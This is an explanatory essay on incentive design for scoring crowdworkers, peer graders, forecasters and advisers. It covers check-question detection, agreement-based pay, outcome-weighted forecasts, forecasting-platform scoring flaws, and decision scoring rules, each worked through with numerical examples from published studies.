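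In their 2020 paper, the researchers tested the method on the logs of two real jobs in which workers classified sentences from political texts. They simulated workers who spent time only on items with at least a 50% estimated chance of being check questions, and who answered at random any check question that the method missed. The first job had 336 workers and 29,594 answers. With check questions cut to 4.4% of the items, the simulated workers eventually needed about a fifth of the original time. In the second job, with 230 workers, 76,183 answers and 4.3% check questions, they needed about half the original time, and their accuracy on the check questions fell by 4%. Average accuracy stayed above the 70% cut-off in both jobs.

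In these simulations, every worker used the tool. If only one in ten did, the server would collect sightings much more slowly, and Checco and colleagues expect the time saved would be negligible.

They also ran an experiment in which 244 workers decided whether customer reviews of shoes and clothes mentioned a problem with size or fit. One group saw no warnings, a second saw a correct warning on every check question, and a third saw unreliable warnings. Workers with correct warnings spent more time on the check questions but did not neglect the others. After the first three pages, their accuracy on ordinary items was 92%, compared with 64% in the group without warnings. Unreliable warnings made no detectable difference.

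This is some evidence that not every worker will exploit such a tool. But the workers knew that the employer had supplied it, and the job had only 100 questions. People who install a tool like this on their own, to get through more work in a day, may well behave more like the simulated workers.

### Paying graders for agreement

A principal who knows few of the correct answers can also compare workers with one another, an approach called *peer prediction*. The simplest version pays two graders whenever they give the same grade. If everyone else grades carefully, careful grading is the best way to match them, so honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by deviating alone.

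Careful grading is not the only equilibrium when graders are paid for agreeing with each other. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider graders who can either judge an essay's quality, which takes effort, or glance at superficial features such as its length and formatting, which takes almost none. Two careful readers sometimes disagree about quality, but two people who glance at the length will nearly always agree. Paying for agreement can therefore reward the shortcut more than careful reading.

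More sophisticated schemes pay graders only for agreeing more often on the same essay than they would on different essays. This removes the reward for calling every essay good, but not the reward for grading by length, because length varies between essays too. Gao and colleagues prove that if a scheme uses only the graders' reports and is designed without knowing how their judgments are distributed, it can't guarantee that honest grading is the most rewarding equilibrium. In a 2020 summary, they add that graders don't need to agree on a single feature, since different combinations of superficial features can lead to similar grades.

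One remedy is to have teaching assistants check some essays and to pay graders for agreeing with each other on the rest. Gao and colleagues compared this with the simpler scheme of paying a fixed amount for each unchecked essay, and found that the simpler scheme never needs more checks and often needs fewer.

Suppose half of the essays are good, and careful graders and assistants each independently judge an essay correctly 90% of the time. A grader earns 1 for matching the assistant on a checked essay and a fixed amount for an unchecked one. The effort of reading an essay carefully is equivalent to losing 0.05. A careful grader matches the assistant 82% of the time (both are right 81% of the time and both wrong 1%). Someone who grades by length, which here is unrelated to quality, matches the assistant half the time. Careful reading therefore raises expected earnings by 0.32 on a checked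 essay. If assistants check a fraction q of essays, careful reading is worth the effort when 0.32q is at least 0.05, so they must check at least about 16% of essays.

Now suppose that graders earn 1 for matching another grader on an unchecked essay. If everyone grades by length, they match every time, and a lone careful reader would match them only half the time. The assistants then have to check many more essays:

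| Pay for unchecked essays | What the checks achieve | Essays to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Careful grading is best whatever the others do | 16% |
| For agreement | Graders earn more if all read carefully than if all use the shortcut | 46% |
| For agreement | A grader would abandon the shortcut even if nobody else did | 67% |

When graders receive a fixed reward, hidden checks only have to give them enough incentive to outweigh the effort of reading. If graders are rewarded for agreeing with each other, the checks must also outweigh the reward they get from using the same shortcut. Because of this result, Mechanical TA 2 leaves agreement rewards off unless an instructor turns them on.

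Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Spot Check Equivalence* that the result depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes a fixed reward for a checked essay, although a larger reward would reduce the number of checks needed. It also assumes that, without checks, graders would do at least as well by taking the shortcut as by grading honestly, even if reading took no effort. Under that assumption, it is not surprising that paying graders for agreement doesn't help.

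In one set of simulations, 50 workers each labelled 50 items and competed for pay that depended on their rank. At a moderate level of effort, simple agreement scores motivated workers better than checking 60% of the items did. But simulated workers who made less effort gave more random answers, so they could not earn reward by all taking the same shortcut.

The two results are compatible. Which one applies depends on whether the workers share a shortcut, and Xu and colleagues accept that they often do. In their example, people rating a language model's answers can judge how authoritative an answer sounds much more easily than whether it is true, so paying them to agree may encourage confident falsehoods.

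### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to check more items. Doubling q halves the shift b/(2q) but also doubles the number of correct answers the principal needs. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of check questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of a labelling job, assuming ordinary workers earn the minimum wage and experts a little over four times as much.

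Extra check questions are less effective when pay depends on passing a test, as it does on Figure Eight. A worker who can pass comfortably has a reason to reduce effort until passing is no longer comfortable. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses this effect for a bonus that depends on n check questions. If effort were fixed, the role of luck in the result would shrink exponentially as n grew, but because workers adjust their effort, the variance of the result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n).

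The principal can raise the stakes on checked items without having to find the correct answers to more items. If it checks 5% of items and multiplies the scores by 20, the expected penalty is the same as under full scoring. Paying Brier scores directly would mean fining workers, which is rarely possible, so the principal can instead pay 20 × [1 − (r − y)²] for each checked item and nothing for the others. The average payment is the same as paying 1 − (r − y)² for every item, but someone who labels 20 items has a 36% chance of earning nothing because none of them is checked. A worker who dislikes risk would then report probabilities closer to 0.5 than they believe. In a course, the stakes can't exceed the share of the final mark set aside for grading. Larger stakes also have no effect on items that workers know to be unscored, and they give workers more to gain from finding out which items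 those are.

New check questions are harder to recognise. Software can generate them, but they must be carefully designed to differ enough to have different fingerprints. Rotating existing questions does not help much. When Checco and colleagues always showed the check question that workers had seen least often, the simulated workers did about as well as before.

Liu and colleagues propose a cheaper source of check questions for jobs in which people choose the better of two responses from a language model. They use a reward model, which predicts such choices, to find the pairs with the clearest answers. For the tenth of pairs with the most confident predictions, the prediction matched the human choice more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets. In an experiment with 90 workers, these disguised check questions separated accurate workers from inaccurate ones better than explicit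 instructions such as "Please select the first option".

The disguise may not be the only reason, since following an instruction tests attention rather than judgment. Choosing only clear cases as check questions also creates a new clue, because a worker who finds a pair difficult can infer that it is probably not a check. The worker then has less reason to be careful on the items that need the most care.

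If the principal picks which answers to check only after workers have submitted them, workers have no check questions to recognise. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) mentions this option, in which experts validate selected answers afterwards. It need not take more expert time. In the job with 2,000 ordinary items, checking a random 5% takes 100 expert answers, the same number as preparing 100 check questions. The principal also doesn't have to pay workers to label items whose answers it already knows.

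The disadvantage of random checks afterwards is that the principal learns less about each worker, and learns it later. On Figure Eight, a worker who finished the quiz and one page had answered 11 check questions and labelled nine ordinary items. With random checks, a worker who labels the same nine items has fewer than one of them checked on average, and the result comes too late to screen out bad workers at the start.

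A principal who draws the checks after the reports come in can also take the reports into account. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, work out the best way to do this when there are two possible grades and students earn a reward only if an assistant checks their grade and agrees with it. In one of their examples, 80% of assignments are good, students and assistants judge correctly 90% of the time, and the reward is worth 25 times the effort of reading.

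A lazy student who calls everything good will match the assistant 74% of the time, and a careful one 82%. Because the difference is small, assistants who check every grade at the same rate must check half of the assignments. The best scheme checks about 10% of "good" grades and about 29% of "bad" ones. Calling everything good then earns little, because "good" grades are rarely checked and unchecked grades earn nothing. With three students per assignment, the assistants' workload falls from 50% of assignments to 18%.

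A proper scoring rule normally stops being proper if the scoring weight depends on the report. The scheme works here because the designers choose the weights to balance the rewards, which requires them to know how common good assignments are, how accurate the graders are and how much effort reading takes. It also reduces a careful student's average reward from about ten times what would offset the effort of reading to about three times, which may be acceptable in a compulsory course but could drive paid workers away.

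## Forecasts that count more when a particular outcome occurs

Random spot checks keep honest reporting optimal because the chance of a check doesn't depend on the correct answer. Public attention does depend on the outcome. After a crash or an earthquake, many people want to know who predicted it, but few look up who predicted a quiet year.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) collects news coverage that follows this pattern. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, journalists paid great attention to the few economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison each, in a trial over their failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015, but by then forecasters had seen that missing a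 disaster could lead to a prison sentence.

### How unequal weights change the best report

Suppose a score counts w₁ times if the event happens and w₀ times if it does not. A forecaster who believes p and reports r then has an expected score of

w₁ · p · S(r, 1) + w₀ · (1 − p) · S(r, 0)

Let W = w₁p + w₀(1 − p) and q = w₁p / W. The same sum can be written as

W · [q · S(r, 1) + (1 − q) · S(r, 0)]

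The part in brackets is the ordinary expected score of someone who believes q, and W does not depend on the report. Under any strictly proper rule, the best report is therefore q:

r = w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p))

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a financial crisis next year is 5%, and the forecast will count ten times as much if the crisis happens. The forecaster maximizes the expected weighted score by reporting 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95), or about 0.34. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.34 instead of 0.05 raises the expected weighted score from −0.45 to −0.33 but lowers the expected unweighted score from −0.0475 to −0.134, so the principal gets a forecast with nearly three times the expected unweighted loss.

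The forecaster multiplies the honest odds by w₁/w₀, so a ratio of 10 turns odds of 1 to 19 into 10 to 19. A principal who knows both weights can recover the belief by dividing the reported odds by the same ratio, unless w₀ is zero, because the best report is then 100% for every belief above zero.

Gneiting and Ranjan proved the general version in 2011. If the forecaster believes that a quantity has the probability density g, and the score for outcome y carries the weight w(y), the best report is the density

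f(y) = w(y) · g(y) / ∫ w(z) · g(z) dz

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 90% chance that a river stays below flood level, an 8% chance of a moderate flood and a 2% chance of a severe one. If the forecast is scored only when a flood occurs, the best report is 0%, 80% and 20%. This report keeps the ratio between the two flood probabilities but gives no chance to the river staying below flood level.

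### The forecaster's dilemma

A skilled forecaster faces what Lerch and colleagues call the *forecaster's dilemma* when people examine the forecasts only after extreme events. They illustrate it by simulating a quantity that has a standard normal distribution, with a third of its variance predictable. One forecaster knows the predictable part and reports the correct distribution. Another ignores it and reports the overall distribution every time. An "extremist" knows the predictable part but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives their average logarithmic scores over all cases, their scores on outcomes above 1.64 (the top 5%), and their scores under a proper rule that emphasizes those outcomes.

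| Forecaster | All cases | Top 5% only | Proper tail-weighted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct distribution | −1.22 | −2.30 | −0.164 |
| Overall distribution | −1.42 | −3.03 | −0.204 |
| Extremist | −5.90 | −1.88 | −2.205 |

The extremist has the best score on the top 5% despite having by far the worst score overall. This problem is greatest when the quantity is hard to predict. When most of the variance is predictable, an error of 2.5 is large compared with the remaining uncertainty, so the correct forecaster scores best even on the extreme cases.

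Selecting cases by their outcome makes honest forecasts look bad even if nobody exaggerates. In the simulation, when the outcome is 2, the correct forecasts average only 0.67, because most of an extreme outcome comes from the unpredictable part. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then checks whether the forecast was good. On such days, even a calibrated forecast will tend to look too low. Selecting cases by the forecast avoids the problem, since the outcomes average 2 when the correct forecaster predicts 2.

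Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. They compared four statistical models that forecast US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011, one quarter and four quarters ahead. Over all quarters, the best model had parameters and volatility that changed over time. When the researchers kept only roughly the most extreme tenth of quarters, those with very low growth or very high inflation, a simpler model with constant parameters and volatility beat the more flexible one in all eight comparisons. All four models also appeared to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which is hard to believe.

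### Rules that stress extremes and stay proper

If only floods are scored, a forecaster who gives too high a chance of flooding is never penalized on dry days. The forecaster's belief about that chance only scales the expected score, so the same report is best whether that belief is 1% or 50%. Whatever its formula, a rule that scores only floods can therefore be proper only if it ignores the reported chance of a flood.

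The *conditional likelihood score*, which Diks and colleagues proposed in 2011, scores only how the forecaster divided the flood probability between moderate and severe floods. Reporting 8% for a moderate flood and 2% for a severe one earns the same score as reporting 40% and 10%, so the rule is useless for deciding whether to prepare for a flood.

Their *censored likelihood score* includes the dry days but ignores the river's exact level on them. If there is a flood, the score is the logarithm of the density the forecaster reported for the level the river reached. If there is none, the score is the logarithm of the total probability reported for "no flood". This is the ordinary logarithmic score applied to a record in which every level below the threshold is entered as "below", so honest reporting is still optimal. The last column of the table uses this rule, and the correct forecaster comes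 first again. The rule is not strictly proper for the whole distribution, since the score doesn't depend on how the forecaster divides the probability among levels below the threshold.

Another repair starts from the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard proper rule for forecasts of a quantity. The CRPS treats a forecast as the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, "Will the quantity be at most z?", with one question for every value z. It adds up the Brier scores for all of them. Gneiting and Ranjan's *threshold-weighted* version gives some of these questions more weight:

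−∫ w(z) · (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the reported probability that the quantity is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. The weight w(z) depends on the threshold z, not on the outcome y. The principal fixes it in advance, so it is the same whether or not y turns out to be at most z. A principal who cares most about floods can set w(z) to 1 above flood level and 0 below it. The forecaster then still loses points on dry days for reporting too high a chance of a flood.

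A single yes-or-no question has no tail to emphasise, but the principal can make the question count ten times as much as others, as long as the factor of ten applies whether the answer is yes or no.

### Comparing forecasts when extremes are rare

A proper tail-weighted rule gives honest forecasts the highest expected score, but it can't make up for a shortage of extreme events. Suppose an event has a probability of one in 1,000 on each of 100 independent occasions. There is a 90% chance that it never happens, and in that case a forecaster who called it impossible every time will outscore one who gave the correct probability.

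Lerch and colleagues found this problem in simulations with 100 observations from a distribution in which very high values are fairly common. They compared a forecast that was half right about these values with a normal distribution, which makes them far too rare. As they raised the threshold, tests based on the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored score favoured the better forecast less often and the worse one more often. If no observation exceeds the threshold, these rules favour the forecast that gave the smaller chance of exceeding it.

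Weighting may not help to tell good forecasts from bad ones. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the most powerful test compares the probabilities the two forecasts gave to all the data, which amounts to comparing their unweighted logarithmic scores. Some simulations are more favourable to weighting. In *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022), weighted rules distinguished some forecasts of several variables that unweighted rules could not. But scores that depend on the outcomes beyond a threshold lost their power as such outcomes became rare.

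This dilemma has affected comparisons between AI weather models and physics-based ones. Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked only at cases where a weather record had been broken and concluded that a leading physics-based model did better than its AI rivals. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, included all the cases. Because the models gave single values, the researchers first turned each value into a probability distribution, using past pairs of forecasts and observations from the test data. They then applied the threshold-weighted CRPS to forecasts for 2020. GraphCast, an AI model, beat the physics-based model on monthly records for every variable and forecast length they tested.

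The two studies differed in more than their choice of cases, but a parallel study by Biegert's team helps separate the causes. It gave four models the same starting data for 2022 and checked their forecasts against the same observations. When the researchers kept only the record-breaking cases, the physics-based model scored best. When they applied the weighted score to all cases, it was best at short range but no longer consistently ahead. The AI models predicted records less often, so they missed more of them, while the physics-based model gave more false alarms. An evaluation limited to actual records includes the misses but not the false alarms.

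Turning forecasts into distributions removes systematic errors, so the weighted score measures how much information a forecast contains, not whether its stated value is right. The result therefore supports a narrower claim than "AI models forecast extremes better". A model that always predicts heatwaves five degrees too cool could get an excellent score, although someone who took its output literally would miss the heatwaves. Extreme cases were also scarce, with only about a third of the locations having a monthly heat record in the test period. The other locations provide no evidence about which model predicts such records best.

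### Questions that close when the event happens

Forecasting platforms can unintentionally create unequal weights. A question such as "Will the prime minister leave office this year?" closes as soon as the prime minister leaves, but otherwise stays open until the end of the year. Members can update their forecasts, and the platform averages their scores over time. If the average covers only the days the question was open, each early day counts for much more when the event happens soon.

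Sempere and Lawsen (2021) showed in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that this makes the scoring rule improper. Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and other sites built by the company Cultivate Labs used the rule. In the paper's example, an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, and the question stays open for a year.

The forecast for the first two weeks determines the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if the event does not. The weights are therefore w₁ = 1 and w₀ = 2/52, and the best report is

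0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 0.74

A forecaster who reports 74% for two weeks and then 0% has an expected score of −0.026, compared with −0.081 for reporting the honest 10% before switching to 0%.

Longer questions allow larger distortions. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and no chance after that, the best first-day report is 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but their calculation uses 1 in place of 1%.)

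Sempere and Lawsen also point to a real question on Good Judgment Open about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The crowd's early forecasts were high, as the flawed rule would encourage. They doubt that members did this deliberately. People may learn from their scores without understanding the formula, and those who happen to start high will rise in the rankings. One question is weak evidence for this, though, since the crowd may simply have misjudged Thai politics.

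The flaw could also affect research that relied on these scores. Good Judgment's researchers became known for *extremising*, which means moving a group's combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Sempere and Lawsen consider an event with a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's open period and no chance in the second. Under the improper rule, an opening forecast of 75% gets the best expected score, so some of the apparent benefit of extremising may come from the rule. They expect the effect to be small and think Good Judgment would have won the US government forecasting tournament that made it well known even without any such advantage.

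### How platforms have responded

Sempere and Lawsen fix this by dividing the total score by the question's scheduled length instead of the time it was open. If an event ends a one-year question after two weeks, the forecaster then earns only 2/52 of the full score. Each day has the same weight whatever happens later, so a forecaster who updates daily does best by reporting honestly every day.

Metaculus already used this method. It told members in *New scoring system* (2016) that the change would fix a concern about early resolutions, and its *Scores FAQ* explains the current rule. When a question resolves early, the remaining days score zero and still count in the average. The platform's example is a question about whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. Without the rule, members could start near 100% and lower their forecasts later, because the question can only resolve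 early if the answer is yes. However, someone who correctly predicts an early event gets a surprisingly small score, which confuses new members.

The repair works fully only for people who keep their forecasts up to date. On Metaculus, a forecast stands until the member changes it. In the two-week example, someone who plans to forecast once and never update does best under the repaired rule by entering about 0.4%, because the correct forecast is zero for 50 of the 52 weeks. The old rule gave people who updated a reason to misreport, but this person would have done best under it by entering their honest 10%, since the average of an unchanging score doesn't depend on how long the question stays open.

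Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had known about the flaw since the government tournament, where it reported the problem but the other participants voted against fixing it. The company's in-house platform for its best forecasters uses a proper rule. It is unclear whether its public site, Good Judgment Open, has changed its rule since 2021. CSET-Foretell later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which RAND has closed and kept as a read-only archive.

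### Impatient forecasters

Giving each day equal weight doesn't remove every advantage of an early yes, because forecasters still receive their points sooner if the event happens early, and people generally prefer earlier rewards. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading CSET-Foretell member on a question about whether the US government would sue a large technology company. The member expected a lot of points if the answer was yes, but a no would take years to confirm, and by then the member would probably no longer care.

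Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, turned this motive into a model. Alice leads Bob 1–0 in a series that the first player to win two matches wins, and a forecaster reports the probability p that Alice will win the series. She can win it in the second match or the third, but Bob can only win it in the third. Let e be the probability that Alice wins in the second match, and suppose the forecaster values a reward after that match 1 + d times as much as the same reward after the third. Under the Brier score, the best report is

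r = (p + e · d) / (1 + e · d)

If the players are evenly matched, e is 0.5 and p is 0.75, so with d = 0.1 the best report is 0.76. The exaggeration disappears if the forecaster is perfectly patient or if Alice cannot win early. If the question were about Bob, the same impatience would push the report down, because only a "no" answer could come early.

The effect is larger over longer periods. For a forecast of when an event will happen, Hoga and Lehmann write F(t) for the believed probability that it happens by time t, T for the time at which it happens, and k for the forecaster's discount rate. Under the CRPS, the best report is

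G(t) = F(t) · E[e^(−kT) | T ≤ t] / E[e^(−kT)]

In this formula, e is the base of natural logarithms. The fraction is the average present value of a reward if the event happens by time t, divided by the average over all possible times. It is at least 1, so the best report is never lower than the honest probability. If an event is certain to happen within ten years and equally likely at any point, the honest probability for the first five years is 50%, but the best report at a discount rate of 10% a year is 62%. As the discount rate increases without limit, the best report puts all the probability at the earliest possible moment.

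To look for this effect in practice, Hoga and Lehmann obtained data on 2,005 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They classified 775 as fixed-date events, such as election results, and 798 as open-date events, which could happen early but not be ruled out early. They analysed 215,581 forecasts by 202 active members, each of whom had forecast at least 40 events of each kind.

Forecasts were close to the observed frequencies for fixed-date events but too high for open-date events. When members gave a probability of 25%, 23.2% of the fixed-date events and 17.1% of the open-date events occurred.

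For the main estimate, the researchers fitted a line for each member relating the observed frequency of events to the forecast. They weighted the forecasts to balance the topics of the two groups. On average, the slope was 0.129 lower for open-date events (standard error 0.012). For events that happened 30% of the time, the fitted average forecast was 32.9% for fixed dates and 36.4% for open dates. For events that happened 70% of the time, the forecasts were about 70% and 79%.

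### Discounting or mistaken beliefs

Comparing each member with themselves makes it unlikely that the gap comes from different people answering different questions, and balancing the topics barely changed the gap. But the stated standard error is probably too small, because the analysis combines the 202 members' results as if they were independent, although the members were forecasting many of the same events. A few surprising outcomes could have shifted many members' estimates together.

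The larger difficulty is that members may have believed their forecasts. Projects miss their deadlines, and dramatic changes that people are discussing often don't happen. Open-date questions tend to be about such events, so honest overestimates could produce the same gap.

Hoga and Lehmann argue against this explanation using 197 questions that could resolve early only as no, which reverses the incentive. Forecasts on these questions were lower on average than forecasts on fixed-date events, as discounting predicts, although Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that the pattern was less clear. Most of these questions were about sports competitions, so they are a poor match for questions about wars and new technology.

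They consider it implausible that a cognitive bias would reverse when a question asks about the opposite outcome. That is a good argument against a general tendency to favour yes, but it doesn't rule out a mistaken belief about the event itself. Someone who overestimates the chance that a leader will resign will also underestimate the chance that the leader will stay.

The gap seems too large for discounting alone to explain. To account for the difference between 23.2% and 17.1%, an early reward would have to be worth about 1.5 times as much as one on the closing date. The median forecast horizon was 118 days and the mean was 227 days. If early rewards arrive sooner by roughly those amounts, points would have to lose between about half and two-thirds of their value in a year. That is a steep rate, though some people may be that impatient about points on a website.

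The highest forecasts are even harder to explain. Open-date events never occurred more than 90% of the time, even when members gave them a 99% chance. A forecaster who believed the chance was 90% would report 99% only if a yes counted 11 times as much as a no. Overconfidence about deadlines is a more natural explanation for these forecasts.

Discounting should also matter more for a member's first forecast on a question than for the last, because the wait is longer. The slope was 0.124 lower for open-date events when only first forecasts were used, and 0.115 lower when only last forecasts were used. The gap between these two figures is in the predicted direction but well within the margin of error.

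Hoga and Lehmann suspect that their study understates the problem, because most people dislike being dishonest, some don't know how the scoring works, and many long-range questions had not yet been resolved. These are good reasons to worry about forecasts over decades, but they do not show how much of the existing gap comes from impatience. The study is strong evidence that members gave open-date events probabilities that were too high, and weaker evidence that they did so to earn points sooner.

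Hoga and Lehmann call for a controlled experiment, which could separate the two explanations, mistaken beliefs and discounting. Researchers could give the same open-date question to two randomly chosen groups, and reward one group as soon as the event happened and the other always on the closing date. Mistaken beliefs should affect both groups equally, so a difference between their forecasts would point to discounting.

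### Four possible remedies

Hoga and Lehmann discuss four remedies for the effect of discounting and favour the simplest, in which the principal asks whether the event will have happened by a certain date and gives no reward until then, even if the answer is known much earlier. Waiting reduces the value of the reward equally for both outcomes, so the ratio w₁/w₀ is 1 again. But a reward in 20 years gives a forecaster little reason to do research now. The principal also cannot delay the praise that a forecaster gets from friends or the press when a prediction comes true early.

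The principal could instead make later rewards larger. If a forecaster values a reward paid in one year at 90% of the same reward paid today, dividing the later reward by 0.9 cancels the discount. This requires the principal to know each forecaster's discount rate and to use a different schedule for each rate.

Removing all rewards would remove both the incentive to exaggerate and the incentive to be accurate. It would also be hard, because reputation can be a reward too. Most Metaculus forecasts earn no money, so if discounting did cause the gap, reputation alone was enough of a reward to produce it.

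The last option is to correct the forecasts afterwards. Hoga and Lehmann object that this requires knowing exactly how forecasters misreport, but a principal who only wants better probabilities needs to know less. If similar open-date events happened 17% of the time when members gave them a 25% chance, the principal can use 17%, whether the members were impatient or mistaken. This requires enough resolved questions of the same kind, and few of the available ones cover long periods, where discounting would distort forecasts the most.

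## Advice that is scored only for the action taken

When a forecast serves as advice, the forecaster's own report can determine which forecast is scored, whereas on a platform that closes questions early, the outcome determines how much each forecast counts. Suppose a company asks an adviser how likely each of two products is to succeed, launches the more promising one and never finds out how the other would have sold. The adviser has given a *conditional forecast*, which contains one forecast for each action, but the company can check only the forecast for the action it took.

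### Steering the principal towards predictable actions

Boeken and colleagues adapt a 2010 example by the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. One action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. The principal takes the action with the higher reported chance of success and pays the adviser the Brier score of that forecast.

| Report for the better action | Report for the worse action | Action taken | Expected Brier score | Real chance of success |
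|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.25 (honest) | Better | −0.25 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 (honest) | Worse | −0.19 | 25% |

By understating how likely the better action is to succeed, the adviser raises its own expected score by about 0.06 and halves the principal's chance of success. The principal could not detect this from its records, even after years, because the forecasts for the actions it took would be accurate and the adviser would look perfectly calibrated.

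The adviser gains because the two actions differ in entropy, p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. Entropy is lowest for the action whose p is furthest from 0.5. If every action is more likely than not to succeed, that is also the best action, so the incentive does no harm. It becomes harmful when a worse action is more likely to fail than the best action is to succeed.

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives an extreme case. The best action leads to one of m equally likely outcomes, and another action always leads to a bad outcome. Under a version of the Brier score that gives 1 to a correct and certain forecast, an honest forecast for the best action has an expected score of only 1/m. With ten outcomes, the adviser's expected score is ten times as high for recommending the action that always ends badly.

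*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a medical example in which certain patients have a 90% chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20% chance with extra care. An honest forecast has an expected Brier score of −0.09 if the hospital gives ordinary care and −0.16 if it gives extra care. The adviser therefore maximizes its expected score by reporting a 90% chance of death with ordinary care and a higher one with extra care. The hospital then withholds the extra care, and the patients die at the predicted 90% rate.

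### Two impossibility results

Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem extends beyond the Brier score. If the principal always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats success and failure alike can both lead the adviser to reveal the best action and strictly reward an honest forecast of it.

The case with two outcomes shows why. Let g(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast for an action that succeeds with probability p, if the principal takes it. The adviser can nearly always get a worse action taken by understating the better one's chance of success, so g must never fall as p rises. But if the rule treats success and failure alike, g(p) = g(1 − p). Then g must be constant, and so not strictly convex, which means the rule cannot be strictly proper even for the action taken.

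A rule that favours success avoids this result. Othman and Sandholm's own rule gives a score of 2r − r² if the action succeeds and −r² if it fails, where r is the reported chance of success for the action taken. This is the Brier score plus one point for success. An adviser who believes this chance is p expects a score of 2pr − r², which reaches its maximum of p² at r = p. In the example, an honest adviser now expects 0.25, while one who steers the principal to the worse action expects 0.0625.

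Even this rule gives no strict incentive for honesty about actions that the principal doesn't take. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, prove that no rule can give a strict incentive for honesty if some action has no chance of being taken. Two advisers might have beliefs that differ only about that action. Any given report then has the same expected score for both, because they agree about everything that could happen. The same reports are therefore best for both, although their honest reports would differ.

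Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result. The principal may respond to forecasts in any way, as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action. For almost any useful scoring rule, there is some principal with whom the adviser scores better by being dishonest, and this time the dishonest forecast is for the action the principal takes. The theorem requires only that a slightly wrong forecast of some easily predicted event can score better than an honest forecast of some event that is hard to predict.

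As an example of how the proof works, suppose one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.1, and the principal takes the second only if the adviser's forecast for it is exactly 0.2. If the adviser is honest, the principal takes the first action and the adviser's expected score is −0.25. If the adviser reports 0.2 for the second action, the principal takes it and the expected score is −0.10. Of that 0.10 loss, 0.09 is entropy and 0.01 is the penalty for the false report.

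No real principal behaves like that, but many use thresholds, which have a similar effect. Suppose a hospital uses a new drug only if the forecast chance of complications is at most 10%. Otherwise, it uses an older drug that causes milder complications half the time. An adviser who believes the new drug's chance is 12% expects a score of −0.25 for reporting 12% and −0.106 for reporting 10%. This small misreport makes the hospital use the new drug instead of the older one.

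The theorem does not rule out a scoring rule designed for one known way of choosing the action, such as Othman and Sandholm's. It also does not rule out payments that depend on more than the forecast and the outcome. Most of the proposed repairs use such payments.

### Taking every action with some probability

Othman and Sandholm's rule works for a single adviser but fails when several experts trade forecasts in a market. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which experts forecast the result of each action, the principal takes the action with the best final forecast, and the markets for the other actions are void. Each expert replaces the current forecast with a new one and later receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's. Othman and Sandholm's rule includes the extra point for success in both scores, so the point cancels out.

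Rewarding an expert only for improving the forecast of the action the principal takes can give the expert a reason to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to report agrees about wind but believes the chance for solar is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the expert reports 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind is certain to lose money, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to gain 2/9 under a version of the Brier score that counts both outcomes. The company ends up with a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5.

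In their earlier paper, Chen and colleagues remove this incentive by having the principal choose at random. The principal can strongly favour the best-looking action, but it must give every action some chance. It then divides the score by the probability of the action it took, which makes up for the chance that a forecast goes unscored. The adviser's expected score is now the sum of the ordinary expected scores for all the actions. This sum doesn't depend on which action the principal favours, and the adviser does strictly best by reporting honestly on every action.

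Randomising without this division would achieve little. If the principal took the worse-looking action 1% of the time and left the scores unchanged, understating the better action's prospects in the first example would still raise the expected score from −0.249 to −0.189.

Dividing by the probability of the action taken makes the payments very unequal. Suppose the principal pays 100 × [1 − (r − y)²] dollars, divided by that probability, where r is the adviser's reported chance that the action succeeds and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The table shows what an honest adviser receives.

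| Chance of taking the worse action | Payment if the principal takes the better action | Payment if the principal takes the worse action | Principal's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $83 | $438 or $938 | 47.5% |
| 1% | $76 | $4,375 or $9,375 | 49.75% |
| 0.1% | $75 | $43,750 or $93,750 | 49.975% |

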